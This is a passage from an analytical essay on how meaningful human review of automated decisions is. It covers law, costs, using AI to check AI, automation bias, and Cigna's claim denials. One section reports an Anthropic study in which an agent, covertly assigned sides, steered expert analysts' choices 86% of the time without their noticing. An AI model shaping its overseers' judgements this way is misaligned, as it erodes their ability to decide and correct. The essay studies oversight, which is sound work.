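The UK has already adopted the more permissive approach. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may make most such decisions if they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. For a British lender, the definition therefore mainly determines whether applicants get these safeguards, rather than whether the lender may automate the decision.

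The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing human involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as creditworthiness. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since taken a stricter view of what should count, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that a person's "mere presence" in the loop does not make human involvement meaningful. The committee argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical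 power to act on that view in the time available.

Independence from the output is hard to achieve. The lender's staff see the recommendation before they confirm it, so it may influence how they read the file. The lender could hide the recommendation until staff had recorded their own decision, but the system would then save them little work. The committee's conclusions do not bind the government, which has not yet introduced the AI bill and the AI regulator that the committee also recommended.

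California's privacy agency wrote a more specific definition in rules that businesses must comply with from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, so it would have applied even to a lender with diligent staff.

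California's wording describes what a reviewer must do, which the British wording leaves regulators and courts to work out. An employee who confirms a refusal without opening the file fails California's second condition. But California's rules set no minimum review time and do not require the reviewer to be independent of the output or to catch any particular share of errors. They may also matter less to lenders than to other businesses, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law.

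Two newer state laws cover decisions about workers. From July 2027, California employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system, and if they rely primarily on one, a human must first corroborate its output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) questions what this achieves when the human checks the output against the system's own numbers. In the lender's case, an employee could "corroborate" a refusal by looking up the applicant's salary in the system's record, where it is listed as 5,200, without opening the payslip.

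Colorado instead puts the burden of proof on the employer. Under rules that take effect in January 2027, if someone reviews an AI system's score or recommendation before or during a hiring decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. According to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), an employer can rebut this by showing, for example, what other material the reviewer examined, how much time they had and whether they could overrule the system. This resembles the EDPS's presumption of automation, but it has legal force, and seeing the score is enough to trigger it. Colorado's approach seems the most practical of these, because the employer controls the records that would show whether a review was real.

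### A necessary link or a means of correction

These laws combine two requirements: a person must be a necessary link in the decision, and a person must be able to correct the system. Either requirement can be met without the other. Baum and Laux call the first role constitutive (a human in the loop, like a gate) and the second corrective (a human on the loop, like a switch).

Some argue that, under the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision is not solely automated if a human was part of making it. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to stop it. To count as an overseer, a person must also be prepared to stop it.

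Suppose an employee at the lender confirms all 2,000 recommendations without opening a file. No letter is sent until the employee confirms it, and Baum and Laux count any compulsory sign-off as a gate, however routine. The employee is therefore a necessary link, but all 40 errors get through. The employee is not an overseer because, even if the screen has a "reject" button, nobody has prepared them to recognise when to use it.

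Now suppose the letters go out automatically and a supervisor reviews the refusal rate once a week. No decision depends on the supervisor, so every refusal is solely automated. But if the rate jumps from 30% to 45% after a software update, the supervisor can halt the system and have it repaired. Baum and Laux class this as asynchronous oversight, which corrects future decisions rather than the ones already made.

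The supervisor can only correct faults that show up in the totals. A single misread payslip changes a day's refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points. If 20 of the 40 daily errors are wrong refusals and 20 are wrong approvals, the total is the same as it would be with no errors. The supervisor alone would probably not satisfy Article 14 either, since overseers must be able to reverse the output in a particular case. The lender might well comply with Article 14 if it added a trained employee who could stop any letter during the hour before it went out. But most refusals would still take effect without anyone examining them, so Article 22 would apply. A company could therefore follow the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue.

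The two articles differ less in practice than in their wording. The authorities' guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so under Article 22, too, human approval is not enough if the reviewer cannot correct anything. But under Article 22 someone still has to be involved in each decision to keep it from being solely automated, whereas under Article 14 it can be enough that someone could have stepped in.

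The classification also depends on where the process ends. If the decision is the letter, the lender's staff are a gate, because no letter leaves without them. If it is the recommendation, the system has already produced it before they see it, and they can only correct it. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their categories depend on how one defines the process and do not settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision whenever the lender draws strongly on it, so a person who signs the final letter may become involved only after the legally relevant decision has been made.

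## Why organisations turn to AI to check AI

Human oversight takes somebody's time, whether that person approves every decision or only steps in to correct some. Many companies say that AI now produces more than people can examine, and that other AI systems should therefore do the checking. The argument from volume runs as follows:

1. AI output grows faster than the supply of qualified reviewers.
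2. Careful review takes a roughly fixed time per case.
3. Human review therefore becomes slower, shallower or rarer.
4. AI review costs little per case.
5. So checking should pass to AI.

Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that people should set the rules and thresholds, while one AI system monitors another and refers serious risks to a human.

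The conclusion follows from the four claims before it only if the AI reviewer also catches enough errors and other ways of handling the volume, such as hiring reviewers or checking fewer cases, are worse.

### What careful review would cost the lender

Suppose a careful reader needs five minutes to open the payslip, compare it with the application and check the recommendation against the lender's criteria. One person can review 96 files in an eight-hour day without breaks, so reviewing 2,000 files in a day would take 21 people. The lender employs two reviewers, and both must confirm every recommendation, so each has about 14 seconds per file.

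The European Commission assumed an hourly wage of €32 when it estimated the costs of the AI Act. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, noted that industry had called this too low. The rate was also for IT staff rather than loan officers, but it is adequate for a rough comparison. At €32 an hour, five minutes of work costs about €2.67. The 21 reviewers would cost €5,376 a day, compared with €512 for the present two. Over 250 working days, that is about €1.34 million compared with €128,000.

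In 2021, the Commission expected much less human oversight than this. It estimated that oversight would cost a company using a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of a full-time job. At the lender, that is 48 minutes a day, or less than a second and a half per application. According to DataGuidance, the study behind the Commission's proposal estimated all yearly compliance costs for an average AI product, including oversight, at about €30,000. That would not pay for half of one reviewer. These figures make sense for a supervisor who watches the totals and occasionally steps in, but not for someone who reads the files.

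Still, €1.34 million a year might be worth paying. If the 21 reviewers caught 30 of the 40 daily errors, each error caught would cost about €180, and a wrongly approved loan could easily lose the lender more than that. The salaries are also not entirely a new expense, because somebody had to decide on applications before the lender had AI. If an unaided decision took 15 minutes, the lender would have needed 63 people. Careful review of the AI's recommendations would reduce the savings from automation, but the lender would still need only a third as many people as before.

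### The bottleneck in code review

The best evidence of a shortage of reviewers comes from software development, where AI writes much of the code and the tools record who looked at it. A colleague usually reads a developer's change before it becomes part of a shared program. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in March 2026 that code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review as a bottleneck, with many changes getting "skims rather than deep reads".

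Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers at many companies. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which developers used AI least with the two in which they used it most. In the high-use quarters, teams completed about three times as many tasks that involved code. The median change spent more than five times as long in review, and the number of changes that went through without review by either a person or an AI rose by 31.3%.

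These figures tentatively support the claim that review becomes slower and rarer. Time in review includes hours when a change is waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily spend five times as long reading. Faros also reports the growth in unreviewed changes but not their initial share. The quarters of heavy AI use differ from the others in ways besides AI use, so the comparison cannot show that AI caused all of the difference.

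Evidence from public software projects points the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined accepted changes written by AI agents. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen towards 14%, the usual figure for human-written code. Developers seem to have accepted much of the agents' work unchecked at first, then decided to review more of it, even as the volume grew.

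That result depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. If this developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than human code. If not, it gets less. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a team's expertise and the way it organises review, rather than AI itself, determine whether review gets better or worse.

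AI reviewers were already doing much of this work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes made by AI agents in popular projects. About 39% had a recorded review, and in 59% of those cases all the reviewers were AI agents. People may have read other changes without leaving a comment.

Assuming that each case takes a fixed time probably underestimates how long people need to review code, because the cases are getting harder. The median change grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. However, when LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed its readers about reviewing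 with AI tools, 29% said reviews took longer, 24% said they saved time and 47% saw no change.

Better tools could also shorten the work. If the lender's screen showed the payslip beside the salary the system had read from it, a careful check might take two minutes instead of five, and nine people could do the work of 21.

Lending also differs from programming because a coding tool produces the code that people must review, whereas the number of loan applications depends mainly on how many people want loans. The lender's volume of work to review would grow faster if it replaced its classifier with an agent. An agent that took ten actions per application would take 20,000 actions a day, and the two employees would have less than three seconds to review each one.

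### Scarce reviewers and who trains them

Catalini, Hui and Wu turn the argument from volume into an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result cannot fall as fast because it depends on human time. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. AI also takes over the entry-level work where people used to become experts, so the next generation has fewer reviewers.

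This is a theory rather than a measurement, and companies can influence the supply of reviewers. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes Amazon as still recruiting junior staff on a large scale. But Amazon has also cut staff. When it proposed mandatory peer review for AI-generated changes to its live systems, Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* objected that this required the people Amazon had been laying off by the thousands.

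The model also explains why a company might knowingly check too little. The company keeps the savings from unverified AI, while other people bear some of the harm. If the lender wrongly refuses someone, it loses the profit on one loan, but the applicant may lose a home. The lender therefore has less reason to pay €180 to catch a wrong refusal than to catch a wrong approval.

### What Amazon's engineer said

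In June 2026, remarks by Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, became a popular argument against human review. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* traces them to an interview he gave to the technology news site The Register. Brandwine's own words were milder than that headline. He said that people are "not terribly consistent" and that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

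*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes the interview at greater length. Brandwine expects someone who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. The article compares this to nurses who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. This experienced engineer's judgement supports the claim that human review becomes shallower, but neither article gives a miss rate.

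Brandwine's remedy also differs from handing approval to an AI reviewer. At Amazon, every agent has its own identity, and logs record whom it acted for. Whoever deploys an agent answers for any outage it causes. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has limited permissions. At the lender, such controls could stop an agent from raising the maximum loan size, but they would not catch the misread salary, because the agent is allowed to refuse loans.

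Amazon went back to human review after it lost orders and revenue in outages, and added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page.

### The price of an AI review

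Anthropic's code review tool uses several AI agents to look for bugs in a code change, filter out false positives and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. At that price, 2,000 daily reviews would cost the lender $30,000 to $50,000 a day, several times the wages of 21 human reviewers.

Reviewing a loan file takes much less work than reviewing a large change to a program, so it could cost far less. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. If a model reads and writes 20,000 tokens per file, at an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, each review would cost 20 cents, and all 2,000 would cost $400 a day. Ten such passes over every file would cost $4,000 a day, and much of the saving would disappear. The claim that AI review costs little is therefore stronger for quick checks than for the thorough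 ones that would best justify replacing people.

People also have to deal with what the AI reviewer finds. The reviewer with a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 128 files a day. Reading these at five minutes each would take almost 11 hours and cost about €340. Anthropic's tool also leaves approval to a person. Since Anthropic introduced it, the share of changes with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%, which suggests that people had been missing many problems and now have more comments to consider.

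Catalini and colleagues accept that human attention is scarce, but they do not think AI should therefore do the checking. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems can share blind spots. Even at 20 cents, a check would be poor value if it missed the same errors as the original system.

### Slowing down or reading fewer files

The volume is partly a choice. If the lender kept its two employees and insisted on five minutes per file, with only one of them reading each, it could decide 192 applications a day. It would then have to turn away nine applicants in ten or let a queue build up, which would hurt applicants too, so hiring more staff would be more sensible.

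A company that slows its AI down or hires people to check it may lose business to one that does neither. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers Who Will Own the Failure*, a May 2026 post on a European Commission forum, claims that no company will slow to human speed voluntarily "because competitors won't". This pressure is a good reason to doubt voluntary restraint, but it is also a reason for a legal duty that binds all competitors equally. By contrast, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, urges companies to deploy AI boldly and not to rely on an "emergency brake" for safety (Moore, 2026, *Get the foundation right*).

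The lender could also have people read only some of the files. Suppose that the system recommends refusal in 600 cases a day and that half of its 40 errors are wrong refusals. With one person reading each selected file for five minutes, the options compare as follows:

| Files that a person reads | People needed | Daily wages | Errors in files nobody reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 2,000 | 21 | €5,376 | 0 |
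| All 600 recommended refusals | 7 | €1,792 | 20 |
| A random 192 | 2 | €512 | about 36 |
| The 128 that the AI reviewer picks out | 2 | €512, plus the AI | 10 |

Using the AI reviewer makes the best use of two people here, but only if its miss rate really is 25%. Reading every refusal doesn't depend on that assumption, and it protects the applicants whom an error is most likely to hurt. Checking a random sample leaves most errors uncorrected, but it shows how often the system is wrong, and the lender could also use it to check the AI reviewer.

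Which files people review matters as much as how many. A lender might send its staff only borderline refusals, assuming that clear cases need no second look. But the applicant with the misread salary would look like a clear refusal, so nobody would open the payslip.

Faros recommends a similar division for code, in which people review high-stakes systems, AI reviews lower-risk ones, and every change gets some review. But it thinks extra reviewers don't address the cause of the problem, and wants companies to improve the code before it reaches review. If the lender's supplier halved the error rate by fixing how the system reads scanned payslips, there would be 20 fewer errors a day. That is as many as a reviewer would remove by catching half of them, and the fix wouldn't add any false alarms.

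### Who gains, and who answers for the errors

Many of the people and companies that call human review hopeless have a commercial interest in the question. Kazim advises technology leaders to invest in AI governance tools, and his company works in that field. Amazon sells AI agents, including a recruiting agent that interviews candidates with no human in the loop. Hembree points out that such agents stop being economical if a person must approve every action. Faros sells engineering analytics, and Anthropic sells both an AI that writes code and one that reviews it.

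*CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don't fully control* (2026) reports that in an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it. IBM has an interest in this finding too, since it offers help with the problem, and its *Trust in AI requires human accountability* recommends IBM's own governance software.

The opposite position also benefits some groups. Human reviewers would keep their jobs, and a large lender with plenty of staff might welcome a rule that a small competitor could not afford to follow. These interests are a reason to ask for measurements, but they do not make the arguments wrong.

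A more serious charge is that automated governance launders liability, letting a company avoid blame by pointing to a series of checks that nobody can be held responsible for. The forum post describes a governance platform that issues a clean compliance report, a company that presents the report as proof of diligence, and a regulator that accepts it partly because its own AI tools give the same result, though nobody has verified the underlying facts. In the lender's case, the screening system could misread the payslip, the AI reviewer could approve the refusal, and the lender could tell the applicant that two systems had checked the case.

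The post compares this market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison fits a lender that buys an AI reviewer mainly to satisfy a regulator, but it fits less well if the lender wants to avoid bad loans and would lose money by relying on a poor reviewer. The post also treats false citations in a court filing by one prestigious law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, as conclusive evidence that human review cannot work, which goes too far because one failure doesn't show how often human reviewers miss errors.

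Human review can shift liability just as well. The Next Web reports that IBM used the same phrase, "liability laundering", for putting a human in the loop. When an employee has 14 seconds to confirm a refusal, the lender gets a signature and can blame the employee if the refusal was wrong.

How well either form of laundering works depends on the law. An article on AIhub warns of an "accountability vacuum" in which autonomous systems act too fast for people to intercept and no single person controls the whole chain of events. It notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. But *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) explains that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. The case concerned published statements rather than loans, but it suggests that a company cannot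 always shift responsibility to whoever might have caught the mistake.

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear more of the harm they cause. Such rules could greatly change the lender's calculation. If it owed €1,000 for each wrong refusal, its 20 wrong refusals a day would cost it €20,000. Seven people reading every refusal would then save the lender many times what they cost, even if they caught only half of the wrong ones.

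## How human review becomes a formality

Paying seven people to read every refusal helps applicants only if those people examine the files and act on what they find. Reviewers can fail to do this for quite different reasons, but the lender's records look the same each time because the employee presses "confirm". For example, if the system misreads an applicant's salary of 52,000 as 5,200, the records won't show whether the reviewer missed the error or noticed it and confirmed the refusal anyway.

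An employee with automation bias opens the payslip, sees the higher figure, and assumes the system had a reason to use the lower one. A complacent employee has time to open the payslip but stopped doing so after weeks in which every figure matched. An employee with 14 seconds per file rubber-stamps the refusal without reading it. An employee without real authority reads the payslip, knows the system is wrong, and confirms the refusal anyway because managers don't want staff to overrule it.

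People often call all of these failures automation bias, the only one of them that Article 14 names, but they need different remedies. More time per file would help the employee who has only 14 seconds, but not one who isn't allowed to refuse.

### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias arises partly because reviewers can save effort by accepting a recommendation before they have looked for evidence. Anchoring also contributes, since people who see an answer first tend to look for reasons to agree with it. A common proposal is therefore to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's.

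In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal on an AI system that was gradually failing. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they answered, while the other half answered first and could then revise.

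With the AI's help, the doctors classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly and 58% of the last ten. In the first block the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the doctors made the result worse. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, and the doctors let 42% of the errors through. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than doctors working unaided. The researchers measured unaided accuracy from the answers that half the group gave before seeing the recommendation.

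Having doctors answer before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, those who answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 doctors in each group and widely varying scores, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it does not support what is a popular remedy. The doctors' unaided accuracy held steady throughout, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations.

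Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI, because their confidence fell faster than their trust in the system. This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right eight times out of nine, so the doctor should usually give way. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the doctor is right in three out of four disagreements and should stand firm, so it is a mistake to keep relying on the old accuracy figure.

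Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. A real system's accuracy would rarely collapse within 40 cases, and these doctors had no patient history to draw on. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is unclear how much the mismatch contributed to the errors. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot a malfunction than a doctor treating one patient at a time, because they can track a system's results over many patients.

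Explanations are another common remedy, but they have done little better. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, published by AuntMinnieEurope, describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, not a statistically significant improvement. Researchers who argued in The Parliament Magazine for compulsory oversight tests also found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of use.

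### Bankers who ignored good advice

Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to lend to or hire.

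The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. In the lending version, each had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and had decided how much to pay back. The bankers' pay depended on how much an applicant they chose had repaid.

Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

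Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. Every user of the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to satisfy Article 14 by making overseers aware of a problem, for example with a banner about automation bias like the lender's.

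But participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred.

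The bankers and the doctors may have behaved differently because their tasks differed. The doctors had to judge a difficult sound with help from a supposedly excellent system, while the bankers could see each applicant's characteristics and already had opinions about them. The bankers rejected plenty of advice and still let discrimination through, so a reviewer who often overrules the machine is not necessarily correcting it.

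### Deferring when no answer is wrong

Some lending decisions have more than one defensible answer, such as how much weight to give a self-employed applicant's irregular income. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied what experts do with an AI agent's advice on such questions. Anthropic published the study and, in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), presents it as a test of whether experts really make the important decisions when an agent does the rest of the work.

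Fifty analysts who specialise in separating cause from correlation worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how an advice programme had affected farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The task included four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent could use only honest arguments, and the analysts did not know that anyone had assigned it a side.

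The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Indifference can explain at most part of this. If both options are reasonable, an analyst loses nothing by accepting the suggestion, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. But analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

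The agent was also randomly assigned a side on the final recommendation, and there its effect was smaller and not statistically significant. But Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the sides the agent had taken, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This exploratory analysis suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, before a reviewer who examines only the conclusion gets involved.

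Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the AI agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People behave similarly without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which listing prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted it, while most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on their professional judgement.

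The study has limits. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side and registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, and the analysts knew the method but not farming. But in a check that KIberblick reports, an agent without such instructions still favored particular options, making the same five choices in 91% of runs.

The analysts did not accept anything wrong, so this is not automation bias in the strict sense. The agent may even have improved their work. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. However, the coin flips determined which side the agent took and apparently not who used it, so the difference may have other causes. An applicant could still object that the software's leaning determined how irregular income was treated and that nobody at the lender made that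 choice, although an employee signed the decision.

### Complacency and rare errors

Complacency comes from the system's record rather than from the recommendation on the screen. Someone who checks many payslips and finds nothing wrong learns, correctly, that the next one will probably be fine too. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an employee who reads 96 files a day comes across about two errors a day, which may be enough to maintain the habit of checking. If the supplier cut the error rate to 0.1%, the same employee would come across about one error every ten working days.

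A more accurate system can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors, but applicants may still be better off. At a 2% error rate, reviewers who miss a quarter of the errors leave ten a day uncorrected. At 0.1%, the system makes only two errors a day, so the lender would make fewer mistakes even if its staff never opened a file. But if a sudden fault, such as a bad software update, raised the error rate to 10%, the system would make 200 wrong recommendations a day, and staff who had long since stopped opening payslips would struggle to notice. The heart-sound trial resembles this case, except that its participants had only ten recordings in which to get used to a good system.

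Rare errors are also harder to catch, even for a reviewer whose attention never slips. Suppose a salary that looks low for the applicant's job appears in 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones, and a reviewer objects only when a recommendation is probably wrong. If a fifth of all recommendations were wrong, two out of three files with this warning sign would contain an error, so the reviewer would object to them and miss only the 20% of errors without the sign. At the lender, where 2% are wrong, the sign appears in 32 of the 40 wrong files and 196 of the 1,960 sound ones. A file with the sign is therefore still sound 86% of the time, and the same reviewer approves it. The lower error rate alone raises the share of errors missed from 20% to 100%.

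When a salary looks suspiciously low, the reviewer could avoid this problem by opening the payslip before deciding. But at five minutes each, the 228 files with this warning sign would take 19 hours a day.

### Why a rushed reviewer approves

Reviewers can rubber-stamp a system's decisions even when they don't trust it too much. The lender's staff have 14 seconds per file, and checking one file properly takes as long as approving about 20. They could think the system is mediocre and still approve everything, because they don't have time to find its mistakes.

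Even without a fixed limit, an employee whom managers judge on speed has good reason to approve. A careful five-minute check has a 1.5% chance of catching an error, since 2% of recommendations are wrong and a good reviewer catches three quarters of them. If only one missed error in ten is ever discovered, careful reading saves the employee from a discovered mistake about once every 670 files, or 56 hours of work. Unless being caught would be worse for the employee than 56 extra hours of work, the rational choice is to approve the files unread.

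This hurts the lender and its applicants, but the lender would have to check employees' work to change their calculation, because telling them to be more careful doesn't. If the lender re-examined enough files to find half of all missed errors, careful reading would save an employee from a discovered mistake about once in 11 hours. Dropping the speed target would also help, because the five minutes would no longer count against an employee who spends them.

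AI agents add to the pressure by repeatedly asking for permission. Amazon's Eric Brandwine expects attention to decline, and Mitchell and colleagues call this decline "approval fatigue". Experienced software developers also take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

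These failures can also reinforce each other. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues expect time pressure to compound the errors that automation bias causes. A reviewer in a hurry has more reason to accept the system's answer.

### Cigna's bulk denials

US courts are now dealing with a dispute over large-scale rubber-stamping. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a health insurer, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. ProPublica cited documents showing that doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. At that rate, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours, compared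 with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory". It says the lawsuits that followed rest on a misunderstanding of how its PxDx process works and when the company uses it. *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That denial has limited bearing on human review, because a doctor can approve a simple matching rule's output without reading it just as easily as an advanced AI system's.

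In a proposed class action in federal court in California, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Their complaint, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, says that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors were not involved in reviewing claims.

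On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. All six plaintiffs lost their claim for benefits, and three also lost their claims for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) and unfair competition. The judge let the other three continue with those claims, given Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

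One of those three has since left the case, under a *Joint Stipulation* of 12 August 2026. The two sides were still gathering evidence on 24 August, when another *Joint Stipulation* recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses would testify only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly.

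If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the files, since 1.2 seconds is barely enough to open one. But the figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If a health plan plainly excludes a treatment, a doctor who spent five minutes on the claim would have denied it too. The surviving legal claims rest largely on Cigna's statement that a doctor would evaluate each patient's need. The lender would run a similar risk if it told applicants that a loan officer reviews every application.

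Training Cigna's doctors to recognise automation bias would probably have changed little. According to ProPublica, they never saw the evidence, so they were not weighing it against the system's answer and trusting the system too much.

### Reviewers who cannot refuse

Reviewers who can reject an AI's recommendation may still not feel free to do so. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's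 summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance.

A lender can take away reviewers' authority to override the software without changing the software itself. It might require a manager's signature for every override but none for a confirmation, or question staff who override more often than average. An employee who finds a misread salary then has to choose between confirming the decision with a click and defending an override to a manager.

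Such rules can have a real purpose, since an employee who can overrule the system freely can also approve loans for friends or refuse people because of their nationality. The bankers in the experiment used their freedom partly to favour applicants they preferred. A reasonable compromise would let any employee pause a refusal without permission and have someone else decide the case. Delaying a refusal letter by a day does little harm, so the lender has less reason to restrict that power than the power to grant loans.

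### Loss of skill

Even if a lender gave its staff enough time and real authority, they could become worse at the job over the years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand a task to AI practise it less, so they lose some of the skill and background knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. As the system improves, they step in less often and get even less practice. New employees may never acquire the skill.

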